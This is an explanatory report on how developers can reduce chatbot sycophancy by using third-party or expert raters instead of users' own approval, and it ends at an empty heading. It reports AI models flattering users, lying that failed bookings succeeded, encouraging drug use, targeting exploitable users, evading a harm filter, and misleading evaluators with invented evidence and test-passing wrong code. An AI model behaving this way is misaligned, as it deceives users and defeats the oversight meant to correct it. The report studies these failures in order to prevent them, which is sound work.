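Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, studied only outsiders' ratings. In three samples totalling 877 people, each participant read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and then rated the chatbot. The researchers found three components of perceived sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement about the conversation. The table shows how strongly each component correlated with trust in the chatbot and with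 the perceived quality of its information in the last two samples.

| Component | Trust | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | −0.08 and 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.27 and −0.33 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.26 and 0.26 |

Outsiders trusted a fawning chatbot less, but uncritical agreement barely affected their trust. Third-party rating may therefore not be enough on its own. Raters may reject gushing answers but still accept quiet agreement with a false claim, the kind of sycophancy that matters most when a user has the facts wrong.

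These are correlations between one person's ratings of one conversation, so they don't predict how often outsiders would choose the endorsing answer in a mixed pair. Rehani and colleagues also caution that the results may not hold for people who are in the conversation. They suggest that people may be less able than outsiders to see sycophancy directed at them, because agreement looks appropriate to someone who thinks their own remark made sense. That would favour third-party rating, but they present it as a question for future work.

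The evidence closest to a direct comparison comes from scientific peer review. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate the quality of reviews written for NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. The raters included the papers' authors, other reviewers and outsiders with relevant expertise. On a seven-point scale, authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their own paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it, after controlling for the reviews' length and their quality as rated by people who hadn't written the paper.

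This part of the study was observational because experimenters can't assign authorship at random. Authors also know their papers best, and some negative reviews may have contained mistakes that only the authors could spot. A rejected paper probably hurts more than a chatbot's correction, so the gap may be smaller for chatbot users.

Goldberg and colleagues did run a randomised trial, but it tested how outsiders respond to length. They padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, raising the average length from 268 words to 755, and randomly gave each of 458 outsiders either the original or the padded version of one review. The outsiders scored the padded versions about half a point higher. Removing the author's stake leaves other biases in place, so a developer who uses third parties still needs to compare answers of similar length.

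#### The missing experiment

A developer could test the conjecture at modest cost. It would first use a short quiz to find people who sincerely hold some misconception, since a crowdworker who types a false claim on request has no belief to defend. Each person would then ask a chatbot about the misconception and receive two answers, one endorsing it and one correcting it. Three people would judge the pair: the person who asked, a stranger who holds the same misconception, and a stranger picked at random. If the person who asked chooses the endorsing answer more often than the like-minded stranger, the cause is probably pride or embarrassment. If the like-minded stranger chooses it more often than the random one, raters probably favor answers that match their own beliefs.

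### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after feeding users' ratings directly into its training. OpenAI reported that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

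OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

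Simple arithmetic shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to this. Suppose that the primary signal scores a correcting answer 0.30 above an endorsing one, and that each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.12 towards endorsement. Any one change leaves correction ahead by 0.18, so a test of that change alone finds nothing alarming. All three together put endorsement ahead by 0.06, and training then pushes the model towards agreement. (OpenAI hasn't published the real figures.)

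Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the update. It later called this "the wrong call" and said that in future it would block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

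The A/B test could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause it. The testers, who judged the model professionally, came closer to catching it. But the episode isn't a clean test of user ratings against third-party ratings, because several things changed at once, OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the company didn't say who had supplied the labels behind the primary signal.

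### Simulated users and a second judge

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had explored the same danger before that update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, booking travel, advice about risky behaviour, and politics. In each setting the model learned to do whatever earned approval, which included encouraging users to take drugs, saying that failed bookings had gone through, and endorsing extreme political views. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details about them and behaved well with everyone else.

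Williams and colleagues then tried a remedy similar to third-party rating. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. An abstract of *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* describes this as using external annotators to "veto" users. The filter reduced harmful behaviour in some settings but backfired in others. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Like the lying, this let the model avoid reporting an error, but it was harder to detect.

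The researchers traced the poor results to two problems. In the booking and risky-behaviour settings, the judge often missed subtle manipulation, so those conversations stayed in the training data. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

Both problems are worse because the judge could only remove conversations. Users' approval still determined which of the remaining conversations the model should imitate, so training kept pushing the model towards the limit of what the judge would allow. A third party who chooses between answers has more influence, because those choices determine which answers the model learns to give. The experiment is therefore good evidence against combining user ratings with a filter, but weaker evidence against replacing user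 ratings with third-party ones.

Williams and colleagues also give a reason to prefer outside annotators that doesn't depend on self-agreement. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. It may have a great deal of information about the user from the conversation and can adapt to that person's weaknesses. Annotators lose this protection when they rate their own conversations, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. The experiments used small models from 2024, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. These limitations make the rates of harm weak evidence about current systems, but they don't affect the argument about what information the model has.

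### Objections to third-party rating

Third-party raters know less than the user about what the user needs. A user can tell whether an explanation was pitched at the right level, whether code fitted the rest of the project, or whether advice suited a boss the rater has never met. OpenAI still finds users' ratings informative for this reason, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Showing raters the whole conversation and a short note from the user about why they asked would supply some of this context. Users should still judge matters of taste, but they have no special advantage on factual questions, such as whether sunlight is white. In personal conflicts the missing context is harder to supply, because the rater hears only the user's side. The chatbot also hears only that side, so the rater can at least judge whether it allowed for the other one.

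A third party may share the user's misconception. The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues were third parties, and they still did worse on the harder items. For popular myths and specialist subjects, a developer will need to combine third-party rating with some way of informing the rater.

Third-party raters may still reward politeness, since a supportive answer can appeal to strangers as well as to the user. Rehani and colleagues found that readers trusted enthusiastic chatbots more. A stranger might also choose the answer that agrees with the user out of sympathy. The best remedy is to match the answers for warmth and ask raters which is more accurate instead of which is better. Warmth is a legitimate quality in an answer, and it is a problem only when the warmer answer in a pair is regularly the false one.

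The last objection is cost. User feedback is free to the developer, as Williams and colleagues note, and grows with the number of users, whereas every third-party label costs money. Ibrahim and colleagues paid their participants a median of $12 an hour, and Naveed and Fain paid about $20. At those rates, a three-minute comparison costs between $0.60 and $1.00, and 100,000 comparisons cost $60,000 to $100,000 before any management or quality checks. Labeling every conversation on a popular service would be far too expensive, but a developer needs third-party labels mainly for prompts in which the user makes a claim.

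Third-party rating adds little cost for a developer who already pays people to write prompts and rate the replies. The workers can swap, each rating replies to prompts that someone else wrote. The main added expense is the time they spend reading unfamiliar conversations. If the reply chosen at each turn determines how the conversation continues, the worker who wrote the prompts can still make that choice, and a second worker can rate the same replies afterwards for training.

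### Setting up the rating task

#### Hide the user's opinion

Where possible, the rater shouldn't see what the user believes. If a user writes "I think the sun looks yellow from space. What colour is it?", the rater can be shown only the question. A rater who doesn't know which answer agrees with the user can't favour it for agreeing. The developer then attaches the label to the original prompt, including the user's opinion, so that the reward model is trained on examples where agreement itself earns no reward.

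Suppose that raters can't see the user's opinion, that 70% of them wrongly prefer answer A to answer B, and that equal numbers of users have stated A and B. The agreeing answer wins 70% of the time for users who stated A (log-odds of +0.85) and 30% of the time for users who stated B (log-odds of −0.85). The average log-odds is zero, so the labels give no general reward for agreement, even though most of the raters are wrong. On false claims, however, the agreement win rate equals the raters' error rate, here 70%, and only better-informed raters can lower it.

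No published experiment appears to have measured how hiding the user's opinion from third-party raters affects preference labels, so this recommendation rests on reasoning. The opinion is also hard to hide, because many answers reveal it with an opening such as "You're right". A developer can cut such phrases before showing the answers, but the rater then judges slightly different text from the text given to the reward model. An answer that carefully explains the user's mistake may also seem irrelevant to a rater who can't see the mistake. One solution is to ask raters about accuracy first, with the opinion hidden, and then show them the full conversation and ask how well each answer dealt with the user.

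A developer can't hide the user's opinion from the rater when it makes up nearly all of the prompt, as when users ask for feedback on their own poem or their own behaviour in a quarrel. The developer can instead rewrite the prompt in the third person, so that the rater reads about a poem by someone unknown or a dispute between two people.

#### Don't ask raters to play the user

Instructions often tell raters to imagine that they asked the question, which may bring back the bias that third parties are supposed to remove. Cheng and colleagues had 804 people read about a conflict in which online commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The participants imagined themselves as the writer and then read an answer that either took the writer's side or didn't. They rated the flattering answer 9% higher in quality, the same gap as in the live study, where people discussed their own conflicts.

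The study had no group that read the answers as observers, so it can't show that the role-play caused the gap. Still, asking raters to judge as themselves takes no extra work. Researchers can tell them that the person who sent the question could hold any opinion, and ask which answer would leave that person better informed.

#### Record satisfaction and correctness separately

Asking only which answer is better forces the rater to trade accuracy against pleasantness, and nobody can later tell how they did it. Asking separately about satisfaction and correctness avoids this. It is better for users to answer the first question and third parties the second, because users who like an answer also tend to think it competent, as the higher trust ratings in Cheng and colleagues' live study suggest.

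The developer must then decide how to combine the two scores. If they are averaged, a large gain in satisfaction can offset an error. Using correctness only as a pass mark repeats the design that failed in Williams and colleagues' booking setting, where the model found unhelpful behaviour that passed. A safer rule is to prefer the more correct answer and use satisfaction only to break ties. Raters judging correctness should then check whether the answer addresses the user's mistake, so that an answer that avoids the subject doesn't count as correct merely because it contains nothing false.

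## Hiring domain experts as raters

Third-party raters may know no more about a subject than the user does. Domain experts, who have professional or advanced training in the subject, are more likely to recognise that a user's belief is false, but they may still choose the answer that endorses it. For example, a cardiologist may recognise a patient's false claim about statins and still prefer the reply that spares the patient's feelings.

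Experts can also share their profession's errors. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) cites research from India in which up to 88% of surveyed doctors said they prescribed antibiotics for viral infections, which the drugs don't treat. Some of these doctors may believe the drugs help, while others probably know better and prescribe them because patients expect it. Either group might prefer a chatbot that recommends antibiotics for a cold, but the doctors who believe the drugs help need better information, while those who know better need clearer instructions about what to reward.

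### The nearest evidence on mixed pairs

No published study appears to compare experts with non-experts on mixed pairs, so any claim about how much experts would reduce sycophancy is an inference from related work.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this remedy. GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Two raters from a university counselling programme and 94 members of the public then marked what each answer did, including whether it endorsed the writer's account of events or judgment of other people. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them (60%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 75%). Lay raters caught 86% of the instances of comfort. They also found answers written as a friend about as helpful as those written as a therapist, although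 the friend's answers contained more endorsement.

The comparison favours the trained raters because their agreement defined what counted as endorsement. A third counsellor might also have missed some of the 30. The two counsellors agreed only moderately on how strongly answers endorsed the writer, with a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Endorsing the writer can also be right, since some of the writers may have been mistreated. Above all, the trained raters marked behaviours and never chose between answers, so they might still have preferred answers that endorsed the writer, even though they seem better at detecting endorsement.

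Raghunath and colleagues asked 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore to choose between pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots gave the same correct diagnosis, but one recommended the treatment in clinical guidelines and the other recommended the drug or injection that local patients expect. Most participants preferred the chatbot that gave the expected, wrong advice.

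These pairs resemble mixed pairs, but the study had no group of medically trained raters to compare with the participants. It does suggest that a correction that explains the error can partly substitute for a rater's expertise. When the researchers added a sentence on why the expected treatment was wrong in this case, preferences in a second group of 100 people shifted towards the correct advice, both among graduates and among people with at most twelve years of schooling.

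Some background in a subject isn't enough for raters to reliably notice sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices solving problems with a chatbot and found that familiarity with the subject did not predict whether they noticed the chatbot's sycophancy.

### Where experts and crowdworkers disagree

Hiring experts is worth the money only if they choose different answers from crowdworkers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups' choices in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time. Some of these differences involved a tie, but the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs (about 265).

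Using only unanimous pairs avoids having to break ties, but it probably selects easier items. Across the whole dataset, the share of pairs with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for ties. The rule matters because the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. If a developer collects only one expert label per pair, a second expert would often disagree with it.

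These results don't show that the experts were right, because MultiPref records preferences and has no answer key. An expert may favour a technical answer that a lay reader couldn't use. Suppose the experts were right on 70% of the pairs with opposite winners. Switching from crowd labels to expert labels would correct the label on 6.4% of all the unanimous pairs and make a correct label wrong on 2.8%, a net gain of 3.7 percentage points. If the experts were right on only half, there would be no net gain. Jha also didn't select pairs in which the user was wrong, so the share of the disagreement that concerns sycophancy is unknown.

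The disagreement is easy to miss in summary figures. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by win rate and got the same order from experts and crowdworkers, because many of the differences cancelled out. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so it may still learn different things from the two groups. Jha suggests this but didn't train a reward model to test it.

Three automated judges, all open-weight language models, agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suspects that the judges' training on crowd labels may be responsible, but couldn't test this. If a developer pays experts to label a sample and has a model label the rest, the model may reintroduce the crowd's preferences. But two automated judges that Chi and colleagues gave detailed definitions of endorsement agreed fairly well with the trained raters (kappas of 0.63 and 0.65),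 so asking a model a narrow question about endorsement may be safer than asking it which answer is better.

### How much more experts know

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how large the knowledge gap between experts and non-experts can be. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question, highly skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

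These scores give a rough sense of how much expertise could improve labels. If people who don't know an answer guess evenly among the four options, a score of 34% means that they knew 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% means that they knew 53%. Suppose raters behave like the hypothetical third party described earlier, who chooses the endorsing answer 20% of the time when informed and 60% of the time otherwise. With the non-experts' knowledge, the agreement win rate on such questions would be 55%. With the experts' knowledge, it would be 39%, which is low enough for training to reduce agreement. The gap would be smaller on ordinary questions, because GPQA consists of questions chosen to be hard for non-experts. Experts also got about a third of the questions wrong, and some of their wrong answers may be firmly held errors instead of guesses.

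Experts seem to use their knowledge when they rate. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), an early study of deliberately flawed answers, expert annotators were good at spotting factual errors. Crowdworkers judging accuracy rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955 on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings. With that gap, the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. But when judging helpfulness, the experts preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowdworkers did.

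### How well experts judge, and how far they agree

Legal tasks often have no answer key, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, used documents that were meant to differ in quality. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", and asked 51 practising lawyers to judge them. When the lawyers compared two documents directly, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents against a rubric, a list of criteria written by legal experts, the one from the higher level scored higher only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Direct comparison was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7.

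The better documents were usually longer, though. Yang and colleagues ran further comparisons in which the lower-quality document was the longer one, and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without it, the rate at which lawyers chose the higher-quality document would fall from 66.9% to about 56%. Length may be part of quality in legal work, where a thorough memo covers more exceptions, so favoring longer documents isn't necessarily a bias. The quality levels were also only instructions given to a model, and nobody established that each "excellent" document was better.

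For mixed pairs, these results favour direct comparison between answers of similar length. They are weaker evidence against rubrics, because about three-quarters of the comparisons between documents on individual criteria were ties. A criterion written for mixed pairs, such as whether the answer tells the user that the claim is false, should separate the two answers almost by definition.

Physicians also disagreed when they judged whether chatbot answers met stated criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbots on health questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) note that the test's makers put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas used a different measure in their own analysis of 60,896 judgments and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said yes to 77% of the criteria overall, and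 two people saying yes at random at that rate would have split on about 35% of cases, so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and on 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. They disagreed on 13.4% when the question was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. Removing the votes of seven unusually lenient or severe physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. People designing rating tasks may therefore increase agreement more by supplying the missing facts than by looking for better doctors.

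Some clinical panels have judged behaviour close to sycophancy. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to people in serious distress. They graded how the model handled emotional reliance on the chatbot and signs of psychosis, mania and suicide risk. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should not affirm ungrounded beliefs linked to distress. Clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, they found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. This shows that clinicians can grade such behaviour at a useful scale, but OpenAI reported no comparison with lay raters.

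In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much worse agreement among three psychiatrists who scored 360 chatbot answers on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when scores depend on the rater and 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but conflicting approaches. One put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context.

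A psychiatrist who wants to keep a patient talking may have a professional reason to prefer a validating answer. More training won't change that preference, and averaging the psychiatrist's rating with that of a colleague who disagrees produces a score that reflects neither view. The developer has to decide how much validation is acceptable and write that into the instructions. OpenAI's panel had detailed guides to desired behaviour and made a simpler judgement, which may partly explain why its members agreed more, though the two agreement statistics aren't directly comparable.

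### Experts misled by wrong AI advice

In a mixed pair, one of the answers a rater reads is false but fluently written, and recent trials show that such answers can mislead professionals. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That half scored 14 percentage points lower than the other after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the loss on each averaged about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

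Experience makes experts less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

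Citations can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then read an AI system's answer with its sources and decided whether to revise their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no cited source supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive-looking citations at random, so the harder questions may also have had more convincing citations.

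These trials probably overstate the danger for preference labels. The physicians saw only one piece of advice, whereas a rater of a mixed pair also sees the correction, which may expose the error. But optimisation may produce false answers more persuasive than those in the trials.

Experts could record their own verdict on the user's claim before they read either answer, which would show the developer when an answer changed their minds. This wouldn't prevent persuasion, because the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave their own verdicts first and still abandoned correct ones. Most changes of mind in that study were improvements (110 corrections against 23 new errors), so a developer should send items on which experts changed their minds to a second expert rather than discard the labels.

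Warnings about a model's reliability also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 physicians. Half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating, derived from three other models, for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked.

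### Selecting and using expert raters

The first step is to match raters' credentials to the specific item, not just the broad field. A question about whether a drug is safe with kidney disease needs a nephrologist or a clinical pharmacist, not just any doctor. GPQA supports this indirectly, since its skilled non-experts did badly outside their own subjects. In HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of physicians judging within their own specialty, but they had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had judged, and they say the test could easily have missed a real effect.

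Credentials don't guarantee that someone will reject a well-written falsehood, so candidates should also be tested on pairs of answers where one is known to be truthful and the other false. General screening may not be enough. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study had passed two rounds of screening, including one on their suitability for evaluating model answers, but they still did worse on harder misconceptions. The study scored each worker by how often they preferred the truthful answer, and an entrance test should use the same measure.

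The test must be long enough to tell good raters from lucky ones. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) gave crowdworkers a short tutorial and then three questions with expert labels, and removed anyone who missed one. The table shows how often raters of different ability would pass such tests if each question had two possible answers.

| Pass mark | Guessing (50% right) | 70% right | 90% right |
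|---|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 12.5% | 34% | 73% |
| 8 out of 10 | 5.5% | 38% | 93% |
| 16 out of 20 | 0.6% | 24% | 96% |

The three-question test rejects more than a quarter of the excellent raters and admits a third of the mediocre ones. A twenty-question test makes both errors much less often. The best questions use claims that specialists judge correctly and most other people don't. GPQA chose the 198 questions in its hardest subset this way. The test should also include pairs in which the user is right, or a candidate could pass by always choosing the answer that contradicts the user.

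Experts should be able to decline items, as Yang and colleagues' lawyers could when a task was outside their field. The developer should then give the declined items to someone else and include them in the results. Suppose experts decline 20% of pairs and choose the endorsing answer in 35% of the rest, while crowdworkers label the declined pairs and choose the endorsing answer in 60% of them. The training data then has an agreement win rate of 40%, and a report on the experts alone would leave out the pairs with the worst labels.

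At least two experts should judge each pair independently. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 75% of pairs and be right on 97% of those. Errors that the whole profession shares will survive, because both experts will make them. Disagreements should go to adjudication, in which the experts explain their verdicts and review the evidence before settling on a label. Unlike adding votes, this means an expert who noticed an error can point it out to one who missed it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had five experts produce adjudicated labels in this way for the examples they used to check their automatic grader.

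Adjudicators should be able to record that a question lacks necessary facts or that the experts disagree about values. If facts are missing, the developer can add context and have the pair rated again. A forced verdict on a disagreement about values would present one expert's values as fact. At MultiPref's rate of disagreement, half of all items would need adjudication, so a developer has to plan for its cost as well as for experts' higher pay and limited supply.

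### Subjects with no recognised experts

No one has the professional authority to decide whether a user was right to skip a cousin's wedding or whether a faith is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate such cases from factual errors by labeling claims as contested, value-based or unverifiable. In their own test set, they also divide unverifiable claims into grounded and distorted ones.

That division suggests a way to separate the parts of a claim that people can judge. Suppose a user writes that a manager ignored an email and that the whole office must therefore want them gone. Raters can't check whether the manager ignored the email, but any careful reader can see that the conclusion doesn't follow. Raters can choose the answer that acknowledges the experience without accepting the conclusion. For contested claims, specialists can still judge which answer describes the disagreement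 fairly. For the remaining question of value, the developer should use raters with varied outlooks and avoid treating the majority view as the truth.

Training raters to recognise particular behaviours may substitute for subject expertise, but a list of definitions is not enough training. Chi and colleagues gave their lay raters a simplified version of the counsellors' rubric, and they still missed two in five instances of endorsement.

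### Questions on which models outperform experts

On some subjects, the model now answers more accurately than the expert rating it. GPT-5 alone answered 92.7% of the questions correctly in the dermatology bank used by Chanda and colleagues, while their physicians scored 70.8% unaided on a sample from the same bank. The exact gap is uncertain because the two sets of questions weren't identical. If those were the true rates on the same questions and errors were independent, the model would be right in about 84% of the cases where exactly one of them was right, so an expert who overruled it would usually make the label worse.

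Showing an expert the model's answer doesn't reliably combine the strengths of the expert and the model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unassisted group. Newer work is more favourable to assistance, but *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, yet physicians using AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

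A model that can answer a question correctly may still be sycophantic and abandon its answer when a user objects. The developer can therefore ask a strong model the underlying question without the user's opinion, preferably several times and with more than one model, and compare the result with the experts' verdicts. Where they conflict, the experts should examine the reasoning and sources instead of deciding by majority vote. Experts remain useful for judging whether the chosen answer corrects the user clearly and includes everything that matters in practice, which a multiple-choice score doesn't measure.

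## Giving raters more time per item

A rater who spends a minute comparing two answers can judge their tone, length and confidence, but usually can't check a claim. More time should lower the agreement win rate when the rater is able to check the claim, for example against a document on the screen or by redoing a calculation. It should do little for a rater who has no source to check against or can't understand the source. GPQA's non-experts spent more than half an hour per question and still got two-thirds of the questions wrong. More time also won't change the choice of a rater who knows the truth but prefers the kinder answer.

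The main evidence comes from studies of accuracy in which no user has a belief that the answer could flatter. None of them randomly assigned raters to different time limits, so they show when extra time is likely to matter but not how much each extra minute helps.

### Wrong answers that survived three minutes of checking

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval made models better at a task or only better at convincing people. They used two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

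People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their outputs more often. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

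| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments from an earlier study | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Laziness doesn't explain the errors, because reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the task, so the decline wasn't due to a few gullible people.

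The trained reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence. The trained programming model's code was harder to read but passed the tests people tended to write. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, leaving the evaluator fully confident in it, but passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. It would have passed four of those picked at random only about once in 200 tries. More time spent on the same simple kind of test would probably not have exposed the program as wrong.

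Wen and colleagues also trained both models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for a right answer and the programming model only for a program that passed every test. Both models improved at their tasks, and the false positive rate rose far less. The misleading behaviour therefore came largely from errors in the training score, and better labels could reduce those errors.

The reading result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the study counted "unsure" as rejecting the output. Evaluators often gave that answer, since the explanations weren't rewarded and many were unconvincing. On programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This run shows what perfect labels might achieve, but a longer time limit wouldn't produce them.

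### Time without access to the evidence

Longer time limits alone might not have helped. The judgments behind the first row of the table came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). According to Wen and colleagues, those raters were told to do their best without any time constraint. Wen and colleagues describe crowdsourced feedback such as Chatbot Arena's as often coming from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute. Yet the false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the untimed judgments and by 23.5 with the Arena votes.

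However, Khan and colleagues deliberately kept the source passage from their raters. The raters saw a question about a science-fiction story, two possible answers, and arguments by language models that had read the story. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, so raters could spot an invented quotation but not a real one taken out of context. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations a model could make up a different story and the rater "would have no means to discover this".

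These raters seem to have used their time. The study reports more than 1,000 hours of judging and 6,476 judgments. If both figures cover the same work, raters spent over nine minutes per judgment on transcripts of at most 900 words. They chose the right answer 88% of the time when two models argued for opposite answers, and 78% of the time when they questioned a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Letting raters question the two debaters after each round made no difference to accuracy. When raters got a debate wrong, it was usually because the model on the correct side had chosen poor quotations, so extra evidence would probably have helped them more than extra time.

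Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage but little time to read it, and Khan and colleagues' raters had time but no direct access to the passage, so the similar rise in false positives doesn't show that unhurried raters fail when they can check the passage. Two other details weaken any conclusion about time. Wen and colleagues don't list the passage among the reward model's inputs, so the model may not have been able to check it either. They also say that people wrote some of the arguments, whereas all of Khan and colleagues' debaters were language models, so some of the judgments may not have come from that study.

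More recent work also suggests that people can't reliably detect a falsehood just by engaging with the argument for it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who were unsure of an answer found AI models equally persuasive whether the models argued for the truth or against it. False arguments were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. High confidence didn't reliably identify those people, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

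The crowdworkers who judged mixed pairs for Sharma and colleagues were in a similar position. They were not allowed to look anything up, so extra time would only have let them reread the two answers.

### Readers with both time and the text

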